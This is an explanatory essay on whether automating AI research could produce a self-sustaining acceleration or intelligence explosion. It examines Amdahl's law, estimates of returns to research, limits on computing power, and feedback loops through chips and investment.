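Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can take over everything except 10 days of human work. If AI does its part ten times as fast as people did, the project takes 19 days. If AI does its part instantly, the project still takes ten. So if 10% of the work stays at human speed, the whole can go at most ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share h of the work stays at human speed and the rest goes s times as fast, the total speed-up is

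1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

| Work left at human speed | Speed-up if AI does the rest 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Running many projects at once doesn't remove the limit, because each one still needs ten days of someone's time. This is already a problem at Anthropic, where AI now writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

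Amdahl's law assumes that nothing can replace the slow work. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution of 0.61, the maximum speedup with 10% human work would be about 367 times instead of ten. Some growth models assume no bottleneck at all. In one of them, described in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, automating 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth. The article treats bottlenecks as important, but adds that they needn't stop the acceleration if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. Even in Amdahl's law, the limit doubles each time the human share halves.

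If AI did 26% of the research instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI probably helps with much of the rest too. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team. If 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without them, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. In a poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate of this multiplier was 4, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high.

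AI progress has sped up less than the use of agents has grown. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributes most of the speedup to AI doing research, though Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds since late 2024.

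### The feedback in three parts

Whether such gains can feed on themselves is the question in the model by Cunningham and colleagues. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if the numbers of people and computers stay fixed. Their condition multiplies three elasticities, each of which measures the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

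- the return to research, which is the ratio r from Jones's equation
- the response of research effort to more capable AI
- the response of AI capabilities to more efficient algorithms

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. From the link between training compute and scores on Epoch AI's index, they calculate that raising the score by one point requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. With r at 1, that efficiency gain requires about 15% more research effort. A one-point gain is therefore enough to produce the next only if it makes research 15% more productive, which is their threshold.

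Nobody has measured that productivity gain properly. As a rough guide, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. If engineers now produce four times as much, their output has grown by about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

The 9% is an average, and the most recent points may have added more. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight added about 19%, which is above the threshold. But people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineering speeds up only part of research.

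The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. Using that estimate in their formula, with the other numbers unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the rough figure of 9% would exceed. If research inputs are growing faster than threefold, as OpenAI's rapidly rising use of agents suggests, the threshold is higher. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop can't yet sustain itself. Whitfill and Cunningham call it "very loose" and a first draft.

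### Why an acceleration might fizzle out

Even if the product passes 1, it may not stay there. AI could cause a growth spurt by improving only some of the algorithms developers need. If training involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can make only one of them cheaper, the total cost can never fall by more than half. A spurt would also end if the part AI can improve has little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

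Cunningham and colleagues also say the loop could slow because better models may need data that AI can't produce, automated research may run out of easy improvements, or computing power for training and experiments may run short. Opposition to data centres could slow it too. Local resistance stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Whitfill and Cunningham don't find the evidence for any of the technical bottlenecks overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

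AI might also become much better at research tasks with checkable answers and not at much else. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They expect the pace of human and organizational change to limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will.

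Some evidence supports this view. Epoch AI found its clearest signs of acceleration in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and warns that other tasks may not have sped up as much. *TasteVal* is evidence against it, since its tasks were open-ended and AI still beat the experts. METR also finds that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, though the gap between their performance on these tasks and on easily checked ones could still be growing.

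A large gap would be more certain to limit AI's effects on the rest of the world than to limit the loop. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop depends only on the abilities that improve algorithms, and the results of many of those are easy to check. For example, timing a training run shows whether a change made it faster. Judgement about which research to pursue is harder to check. OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the key ideas behind its newest models, although some who work on pre-training said they had developed ideas with an AI agent.

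## Measured returns to AI research, and how long they could last

Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research, r, at 1 when they asked whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. If AI research were fully automated, progress would speed up if r were above 1 and slow down if it were below, so a small error in either direction would change the answer. Published estimates for software range from about 0.8 to 4, mostly because researchers disagree about what to count as research and as progress.

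### Comparing two growth rates

The simplest way to estimate r uses only the growth rates of software quality and research effort. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of software quality A is proportional to E<sup>λ</sup>/A<sup>β</sup>, where E is research effort. This rate can stay constant only if E<sup>λ</sup> and A<sup>β</sup> grow equally fast, which means that λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A. So r, which is λ/β, equals the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort, or the number of times quality doubles for each doubling of effort.

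*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, including Jones, made this method well known. Its most famous finding is that keeping chip density doubling every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In 42 years, chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled only a little over four times. That gives an r of about 5, even though people often cite the finding as evidence that research runs into diminishing returns. This did not lead to runaway growth in chip density because people still did most of the research.

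For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found an r of only 0.32, so doubling research effort raises productivity by about 25%. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* repeats the calculation with a different statistical method and gets 0.25. The same research group has estimated r for several kinds of software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects these estimates and adds some rougher ones:

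| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Stockfish, a chess engine | 0.83 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | 4 |
| AI chips, 2006–2022 | 5 |
| Computer hardware, long run | 7 |

### How good the software estimates are

The best data are for Stockfish, because its developers estimate how much playing strength each update adds. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research input by the number of tests on proposed changes. The resulting estimate is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, only about one standard error below the threshold of 1. Epoch AI gives this estimate more weight than the others and calls it weak evidence against a runaway.

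For vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and satisfiability, Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress over several years, and used the number of people publishing papers as the input. With so little data, the estimates depend heavily on the researchers' prior assumptions. All four central estimates are above 1, but none significantly so.

The estimate for algorithms in general is even cruder. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by roughly 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an estimate of 4, but few of those programmers were trying to improve algorithms.

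*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains why estimates of r depend heavily on which researchers are counted as the input. For chess engines, the input could be the few people who work on the best engines or everyone who studies game-playing programs. Suppose that engines become twice as efficient every year, while the narrow group doubles every year and the broad group doubles every three years. Then r is 1 for the narrow group and 3 for the broad one. Small new groups usually grow faster, so a narrow definition tends to give a lower r.

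Bloom and colleagues left out some fields for this reason. They had a good record of the falling price of light, for example, but couldn't work out how much of the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs to include. Erdil and colleagues add that often no measure of research input fits the data significantly better than assuming that research effort has no effect. Research clearly does have an effect, so this mainly shows how weakly the data constrain r.

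### Ho and Whitfill's three fields

Chan and colleagues use estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published through Epoch AI in 2025. Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using academic publications to estimate how many people worked in each field. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values well below 1.

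A count of authors can miss much of the research behind an improvement. For instance, language models use "residual connections", which let information skip over layers of a network. These came largely from computer vision, but a count of language-model authors leaves out the vision researchers who developed them. Such omissions bias the estimate of r only if the number of uncounted researchers grew at a different rate from the number counted. If it grew more slowly, total research input also grew more slowly than the count suggests, and the true r is higher. Adding every vision paper wouldn't fix this, because most of them had nothing to do with language models.

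Ho and Whitfill's second method counts computers as well as people. In the years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. About two-thirds of research spending went on computing, and weighting the two growth rates accordingly gives total research input growing about 3.2-fold a year. The efficiency of training grew about threefold a year, so r is about 0.95, half the estimate from counting publications.

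The weights hardly affect this result. If computing accounts for 59% of spending, r is 0.98, and if it accounts for 75%, r is 0.93. The rate of software progress matters far more. Keeping the same growth in research input and using other published rates of progress, most of which Cunningham and colleagues list, gives:

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | What the gain covers | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
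| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small models | 0.35 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, frontier models | 0.80 |
| 3-fold | Initial training, all models | 0.95 |
| 6-fold | Benchmark scores | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | All of training | 2.0 |

People who agree about everything else can therefore expect either a runaway or a sharp slowdown in progress, depending on whether they accept the highest or the lowest rate. The growth of research input is also less certain than it was. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If this made total research input grow much faster than threefold a year, progress would also have to speed up to keep r at 1.

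All these values come from a period when the supply of computers was growing. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if the supply were fixed, r could fall to a third of its measured value, depending on how well labour can replace computing power. That would put all their central estimates below 1.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of the historical record will add little, and propose experiments instead. One would measure how much software progress comes from better data. Another would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how many improvements they find. A third would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. They acknowledge that only companies that can afford a frontier training run could do the most informative version of the third experiment.

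Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute for the second experiment. AI companies could ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would only be opinions, but they would come from people who choose between more researchers and more computing power every year.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post, is more pessimistic about experiments. It argues that AI will probably still be unable to do all of the research over the next year or two, so its returns will diminish as it uses up the improvements it can find. Experiments in that period would show diminishing returns whether or not a fully automated loop could later keep going. This is a fair objection to experiments that test AI agents, but it applies less to those on data and scale, which don't depend on who does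 the research.

### Ten times faster in seventeen months

Chan and colleagues' example averages Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The growth rate of software quality, A, is then proportional to A<sup>0.39</sup>, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Progress becomes ten times as fast as today after 8.5 doublings, or about 17 months, when A has risen about 370-fold.

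With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last:

| Doubling | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01: length | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01: total time | λ = 0.8, β = 1: length | λ = 0.8, β = 1: total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 11 months | 5.9 months | 16 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14 months | 7.8 months | 30 months |
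| 7th | 0.9 months | 16 months | 10 months | 50 months |
| 9th | 0.5 months | 17 months | 14 months | 75 months |

The two cases are fairly close for the first year. But by the time software has improved 370-fold in the first case, it has improved only about ninefold in the second.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe because it means that doubling the number of researchers *more* than doubles the pace of progress, the opposite of "stepping on toes". Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, and hope that the data determine the ratio λ/β better than either number separately. But the ratio alone doesn't determine how quickly progress accelerates. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.43, r is still 1.39, but each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. Progress then takes about three years to become ten times as fast, and software must improve about a million-fold to get there, instead of 370-fold.

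Progress could still be fast with r below 1, because full automation could give a large boost at the start. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software improves about 30-fold within the first year.

### Reasons the true value may be lower or higher

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden start from the estimate for computer vision and adjust it step by step for a future in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers:

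| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the initial training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no bigger computers on which to find new methods | 1.7 |
| Earlier AI systems have already found the easy improvements | 1.2 |

The adjustments matter more than the original measurement, and several are little better than guesses. The first doubles r, because a company that can train a model twice as efficiently can have smarter researchers instead of just more of them. Small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. The final estimate of r would be about 1.0 with the lower figure and 1.5 with the higher. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson had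 earlier guessed 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 with fixed hardware.

The reduction from 3 to 1.7 is one of the better-supported steps. OpenAI found that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy in image recognition halved every 16 months. Epoch AI, whose broader measure includes progress at new and larger scales, found that the computing needed halved every nine months. Some of the apparent progress in software may therefore come from having bigger computers to try new methods on.

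Gundlach and colleagues provide stronger evidence of this for language models. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for data and other improvements they didn't test, they can explain only a 76-fold gain in efficiency for small models. On a logarithmic scale, that is 43% of the estimated 22,000-fold gain. Reducing the rate of progress to 43% of its estimated value would lower Ho and Whitfill's r for language models from 1.9 to about 0.8.

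That is probably too pessimistic for a frontier company, which already has enough computers to benefit from methods that work only at large scale, and may find more such methods. The extrapolation to large models is also uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, estimates a sevenfold gain from the switch to transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold gain at 2023 budgets.

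Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how growth in computing power can be mistaken for better algorithms. In their example, capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of algorithms. If A is already well above T, then ten times as much compute raises capability 100-fold. The usual method would attribute a tenfold gain to compute and another tenfold gain to better algorithms, even though the algorithms had not improved. If T then stopped growing, better algorithms would not raise capability at all.

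Other errors could make the published estimates too low. Most cover only a model's initial training, so they leave out later improvements such as reasoning and tool use. They also count how many researchers AI could replace, but ignore the possibility that a better AI could have ideas that no number of weaker ones would have. If experiments become too expensive, AI systems may get better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

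### How far software could improve

Whatever r is now, it must eventually fall below 1, because a given amount of computing power limits what software can do. No program will let a pocket calculator match a top scientist. At the limit, r is zero because further research no longer improves the software.

Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect this limit to be only slightly above human ability. Humans are presumably just the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent beings possible. This makes a limit at the human level unlikely, but it doesn't show how far above that level the limit is.

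Davidson and Houlden try to estimate the distance by using human learning as a halfway point. They assume that training the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10<sup>28</sup> operations, while a human brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> in the course of a person's learning. Catching up with people would therefore take a gain of about four orders of magnitude, or 10,000-fold. Because both numbers are uncertain, they allow for two to six. They then list ways in which learning could become more efficient than it is in people:

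| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological limits on wiring and signals | 3 to 100 times |
| A combination of the best human variations | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning rules than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
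| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying these together gives about 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. They lower the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap, so the total distance from the first such AI to the limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

The largest item is also the most doubtful. For language models, the best use of computing power is to train on about 20 tokens (word fragments) for each parameter. A brain has perhaps 10<sup>14</sup> synapses and, if it takes in one piece of data per second, receives about 10<sup>9</sup> in 30 years. By the same standard, the brain is far too large for its data. But a second of sight and hearing contains much more information than a token, and nobody knows whether the rule for language models applies to brains.

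Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the total is far larger than any recorded gain. Their best example was a model like GPT-2, for which training became 100 times more efficient in three years. The more recent estimate of 700-fold in seven years is still less than three orders of magnitude. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an explosion based on software alone would last for more than one order of magnitude.

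### How fast progress could get before it slows

To turn these estimates into a forecast, Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software quality and reaches zero when software reaches its limit. They also assume that full automation immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, and that computers don't become more numerous or powerful. In about 60% of their simulations, at least three years' worth of AI progress happens within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years' worth does. Because they attribute half of recent AI progress to software, three years' worth of progress in one year requires software to advance six times as fast as before.

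The initial jump accounts for nearly all of this result. Under the assumed range, the jump has a 60% chance of being at least sixfold and a 17% chance of being at least twentyfold. The simulations give 57% and 18%. Feedback speeds up progress in some simulations and slows it in others, and the effects roughly cancel out. With the median values, r starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to the limit. By then, feedback has made progress only about 10% to 30% faster than it was just after the jump.

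The forecast is therefore better evidence for a sudden speed-up than for a runaway, and the size of the jump is based largely on opinions. In one survey, five AI researchers' estimates of how much full automation would speed up AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. Davidson and Houlden also point out that AI systems will already have sped up research before full automation arrives, so the jump may be smaller than they assume.

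The same rule for falling returns changes the seventeen-month example. If r starts at 1.39 and falls steadily to zero, progress never reaches ten times its starting speed. It peaks at 2.3 times if the limit is 6 orders of magnitude away, 4.6 times if it is 11, and 9.2 times if it is 16. But nobody has evidence that r would fall this steadily. It could stay near its starting value until software was within a factor of ten of the limit, and then even a limit 6 orders of magnitude away would leave room for a tenfold acceleration. It could also drop below 1 almost at once, if most of the remaining improvements required larger experiments than existing computers could run.

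## Computing power and money as further costs

An AI company with millions of automated researchers would still have to test their ideas, and most tests in machine learning involve training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The total cost function C(I) does not include this computing power. A self-improvement loop could therefore have enough labour and still slow down for lack of computers or the money to buy them.

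### What unlimited labour could do with a fixed number of computers

Economists often combine two inputs in a function with a constant elasticity of substitution. For AI research it is

F = [αK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

K is the computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and F is the effective research effort, which replaces E in Jones's equation. The weight α shows how much computing power matters relative to labour. The exponent ρ is related to the elasticity of substitution σ by ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, so ρ is negative when σ is below 1.

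Suppose K and L both start at 1, and labour grows while K stays fixed. If ρ is negative, L<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero, so F approaches α<sup>1/ρ</sup> and never passes it. With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, this ceiling is (1/2)<sup>−5</sup>, or 32. Other values of ρ, still with equal weights, give these speeds relative to the start:

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited |
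|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

The first tenfold increase in labour has much the same effect in every row except the top one. So a company would have trouble telling from its early experience with AI researchers how soon computing power would limit them.

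The weights matter as much as ρ. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, α is the share of research spending that goes to computing. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts that share at about two-thirds, which makes the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 only 1.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 7.6.

If ideas get harder to find, a ceiling on research effort rules out a singularity, because the work supply W stops rising while the effort needed for further progress keeps growing. An intelligence explosion is still possible. Suppose software has been improving threefold a year, λ and β are both 1, and labour suddenly becomes unlimited. With a ceiling of 32, software improves 32-fold in under eleven months instead of about three years. By then, improvements are so hard to find that progress has slowed to its original rate, and it keeps slowing. With a ceiling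 of 2, the company reaches its first doubling about two months early and gains little else.

Buying more computers raises the ceiling in proportion. Software can then keep improving, but its long-run growth rate is r times the growth rate of the stock of computers, however many AI researchers there are. In the example with a ceiling of 32, unlimited labour would put software about three years ahead of schedule, and the lead would then stop growing.

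### Two elasticities from the same four companies

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out when growth is singular with a fixed stock of computers in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. In the notation of Jones's equation, their conditions are:

- λ > β if σ is above 1
- (1 − α)λ > β if σ equals 1
- β < 0 if σ is below 1

When σ = 1, there is no ceiling, but if computing takes two-thirds of the budget, an explosion requires the returns to research, r, to exceed 3 instead of 1. When σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

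They tried to measure σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all. If a company keeps its costs as low as possible, its use of computing power per researcher should follow relative prices:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage and p is the price of computing. If computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company with σ = 0.5 buys about three times as much of it per researcher, while a company with σ = 2 buys a hundred times as much. The four companies bought much more computing as its price fell, which gave an estimated σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If σ is that high, labour is a good substitute for computing power and there would be no ceiling.

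Whitfill and Wu then replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. They calculated this number by dividing research computing by the computing used for frontier training, with a constant for how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Although computing became cheaper, frontier models grew so much that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they had no good substitute for these experiments. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

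I would be wrong to treat these as two equally good measurements with opposite results.

The near-frontier estimate depends on figures for research computing, where the data are weakest. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures, so they assumed that research computing was one-third of training computing at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in 2024 that implies research computing was nine times training computing, probably because it counts much more of the training as experiments.

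A constant error in this ratio would be harmless, but a ratio that changed over time would bias both results. As Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, the assumption also holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Computing power for training then appears on both sides of the regression, so the estimate depends only on how headcount moved with prices. The model's very close fit (an R² of 0.98) is therefore not good evidence that it is correct.

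The near-frontier estimate stays close to or below zero in every check. The estimate for raw computing power is less stable, falling to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 with a different calculation of computing prices. The paper calls the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and, with equal weights, implies a ceiling of about 325.

### Why better algorithms may not allow more useful experiments

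Better algorithms can ease a shortage of computers by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, but only if the experiments can stay at a fixed level of capability and don't have to keep up with the frontier.

Suppose a company has 100 units of computing for experiments, its largest training run also takes 100 units, and an experiment is useful only if it is at least 1% as large as that run. The company can run 100 useful experiments of one unit each. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, it can repeat the old experiments with half a unit each, and so run 200 of them. But the 100-unit training run now produces a better model, and a useful experiment again needs a full unit, so the company can still run only 100. In the formula, efficiency multiplies both research computing and training computing, so it cancels out of the ratio.

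The company could avoid this by keeping its frontier fixed for a while and training each new model to the same level of capability with less computing. Every doubling of efficiency would then double the number of experiments. If the same advance also doubled the number of AI researchers the company could run, both inputs would double, and so would F, whatever the value of σ. Growth would then be singular whenever r was above 1. At first, the number of AI researchers would explode, rather than their ability. This scenario requires the algorithms for training and for running models to improve together.

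Smaller experiments could also ease the limit on computing power. If a test at 0.01% of frontier scale were as informative as one at 1%, the company could run 100 times as many. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson treats as a crux of the debate whether the most important improvements carry over from small models to large ones or take a great deal of computing to demonstrate. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are discouraging, since most of the gain they measured came from improvements that work best at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticizes earlier forecasts of an explosion for neglecting such improvements, but adds that some of those forecasts also assumed too little software progress, which is an error in the other direction.

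### Davidson's case against a hard bottleneck

Researchers at Epoch AI originally took their value of σ from a study of American manufacturing, which put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. They argued that a similar value in AI research would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which reconstructs the objection as a ceiling of about six times the current speed.

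Davidson argues most convincingly that factories are a poor guide to an intelligence explosion. Studies of σ often cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, probably because firms find new ways to use whichever input is plentiful. A workforce of fast AI systems might reorganise its research in days or weeks.

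The manufacturing studies also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. If that is right, human talent alone could exceed the ceiling of 5.7. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but Davidson's conversations with researchers suggest the same. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible because unlimited excellent researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and speed up every piece of code.

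From this Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that computing power would hold back an explosion only in its later stages. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance of a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. However, the ceilings in this argument assume equal weights. If computing has a weight of two-thirds, even ρ = −0.2 gives a ceiling Davidson considers too low to be believable, so either ρ is closer to zero or the intuition about ceilings is wrong.

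History provides a better test. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that computing for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and research labour by only three or four. If σ were 0.7 and the two inputs were in balance today, doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by only about 1%, which is hard to believe. Davidson found this a compelling argument against a low σ for raw computing power, but less so for near-frontier experiments, whose number has grown far less.

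Davidson answers that the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of computing, and that algorithmic progress still hasn't slowed. Another commenter replies that this may not be true of individual companies. The 90% figure for OpenAI supports that reply, since that share would have been enough for about 900 experiments at 1% of the size of the company's final training runs.

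But a constant number of experiments is also a problem for the view that experiments are a bottleneck. If labour can't replace experiments and their number hasn't changed, then research effort hasn't grown, yet algorithms have kept improving about threefold a year. Either ideas haven't been getting harder to find, or researchers have learned to get more out of each experiment. In both cases, a fixed number of experiments limits progress less than it seems to.

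Ho and Whitfill later gave a more modest version of Epoch AI's objection that doesn't depend on a ceiling. Even with σ at 1, accounting for fixed hardware lowers all their estimates of r below 1, though Davidson and Houlden make a much smaller reduction. So even if Davidson is right that there is no hard bottleneck, a runaway on fixed hardware could still fail. Tadepalli's simulations don't help settle this, because the model uses computers only to run AI researchers and leaves out experiments.

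### Loops that pass through chips and investment

All these results assume a fixed number of computers, which is reasonable over a few months but not over several years. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI can also improve and pay for its own hardware, through two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive. For example, better software helps to design chips, and better chips run more AI. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

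A simplified case with two fields, software and chips, shows how weak feedback loops can add up. Suppose AI does all the software research but only 5% of the chip research, so that doubling the AI workforce raises chip research effort by about 3.5%. Let r be 0.8 for software and 5 for chips, which are both published estimates.

1. A doubling of the AI workforce supports 0.8 doublings of software quality.
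2. It also supports 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 doublings of chip quality.
3. Better software and better chips both let the company run more AI researchers, so the workforce grows by 1.05 doublings.

Since 1.05 is above 1, growth accelerates, even though growth from software alone would have faded. If the extra output also pays for 0.1 doublings in the number of chips, the total rises to 1.15.

In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. They also find that a little automation outside software can sustain a self-improvement loop that would otherwise slow down.

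The simplified case also shows where such a result is fragile. The high r for chips comes from counting researchers and leaves out the rising cost of the factories that make each new generation of chips. With an r of 3 instead of 5, the total without investment falls to 0.95. If the loop needs better chips to accelerate, it can't go much faster than manufacturers can produce them.

### Who pays for the computers

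Cunningham and colleagues apply the same method to a single AI company and to a whole economy. For a company, the economic loop already exists, because better models bring in more revenue, which buys more computers and data, which produce better models. Revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year. But outside investors fund most of their spending, so the loop depends on what investors expect as well as on what AI earns. A single company can also buy more chips without raising their price much, but the AI industry as a whole can't.

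The loop through the wider economy is harder to find in the data. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. Gains of that size would pay for very little extra research, though AI may improve faster than executives expect.

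Research budgets offer another check on the loop. Cunningham and colleagues use older studies to estimate that each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index has the same effect as 16% to 35% more computing for running AI researchers. The benefit to research as a whole depends on the share of the budget spent on running them. To reach the threshold of 15% more productive research per point, that share would have to be at least about half, and at the low end of the range even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough. Companies don't publish the share. It is probably still well below half, though it must have risen quickly if other companies have increased their use of coding agents as fast as OpenAI has.

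The world's stock of AI computing has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Suppose that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation as the year before. Spending must then grow about 2.4-fold a year to sustain this growth. If spending starts at 1% of the world's output, it equals all of that output in a little over five years. Cunningham and colleagues call this problem "running out of GDP". Growth in computing must therefore slow within about the six years of the simulation, unless AI has made the economy much larger by then.

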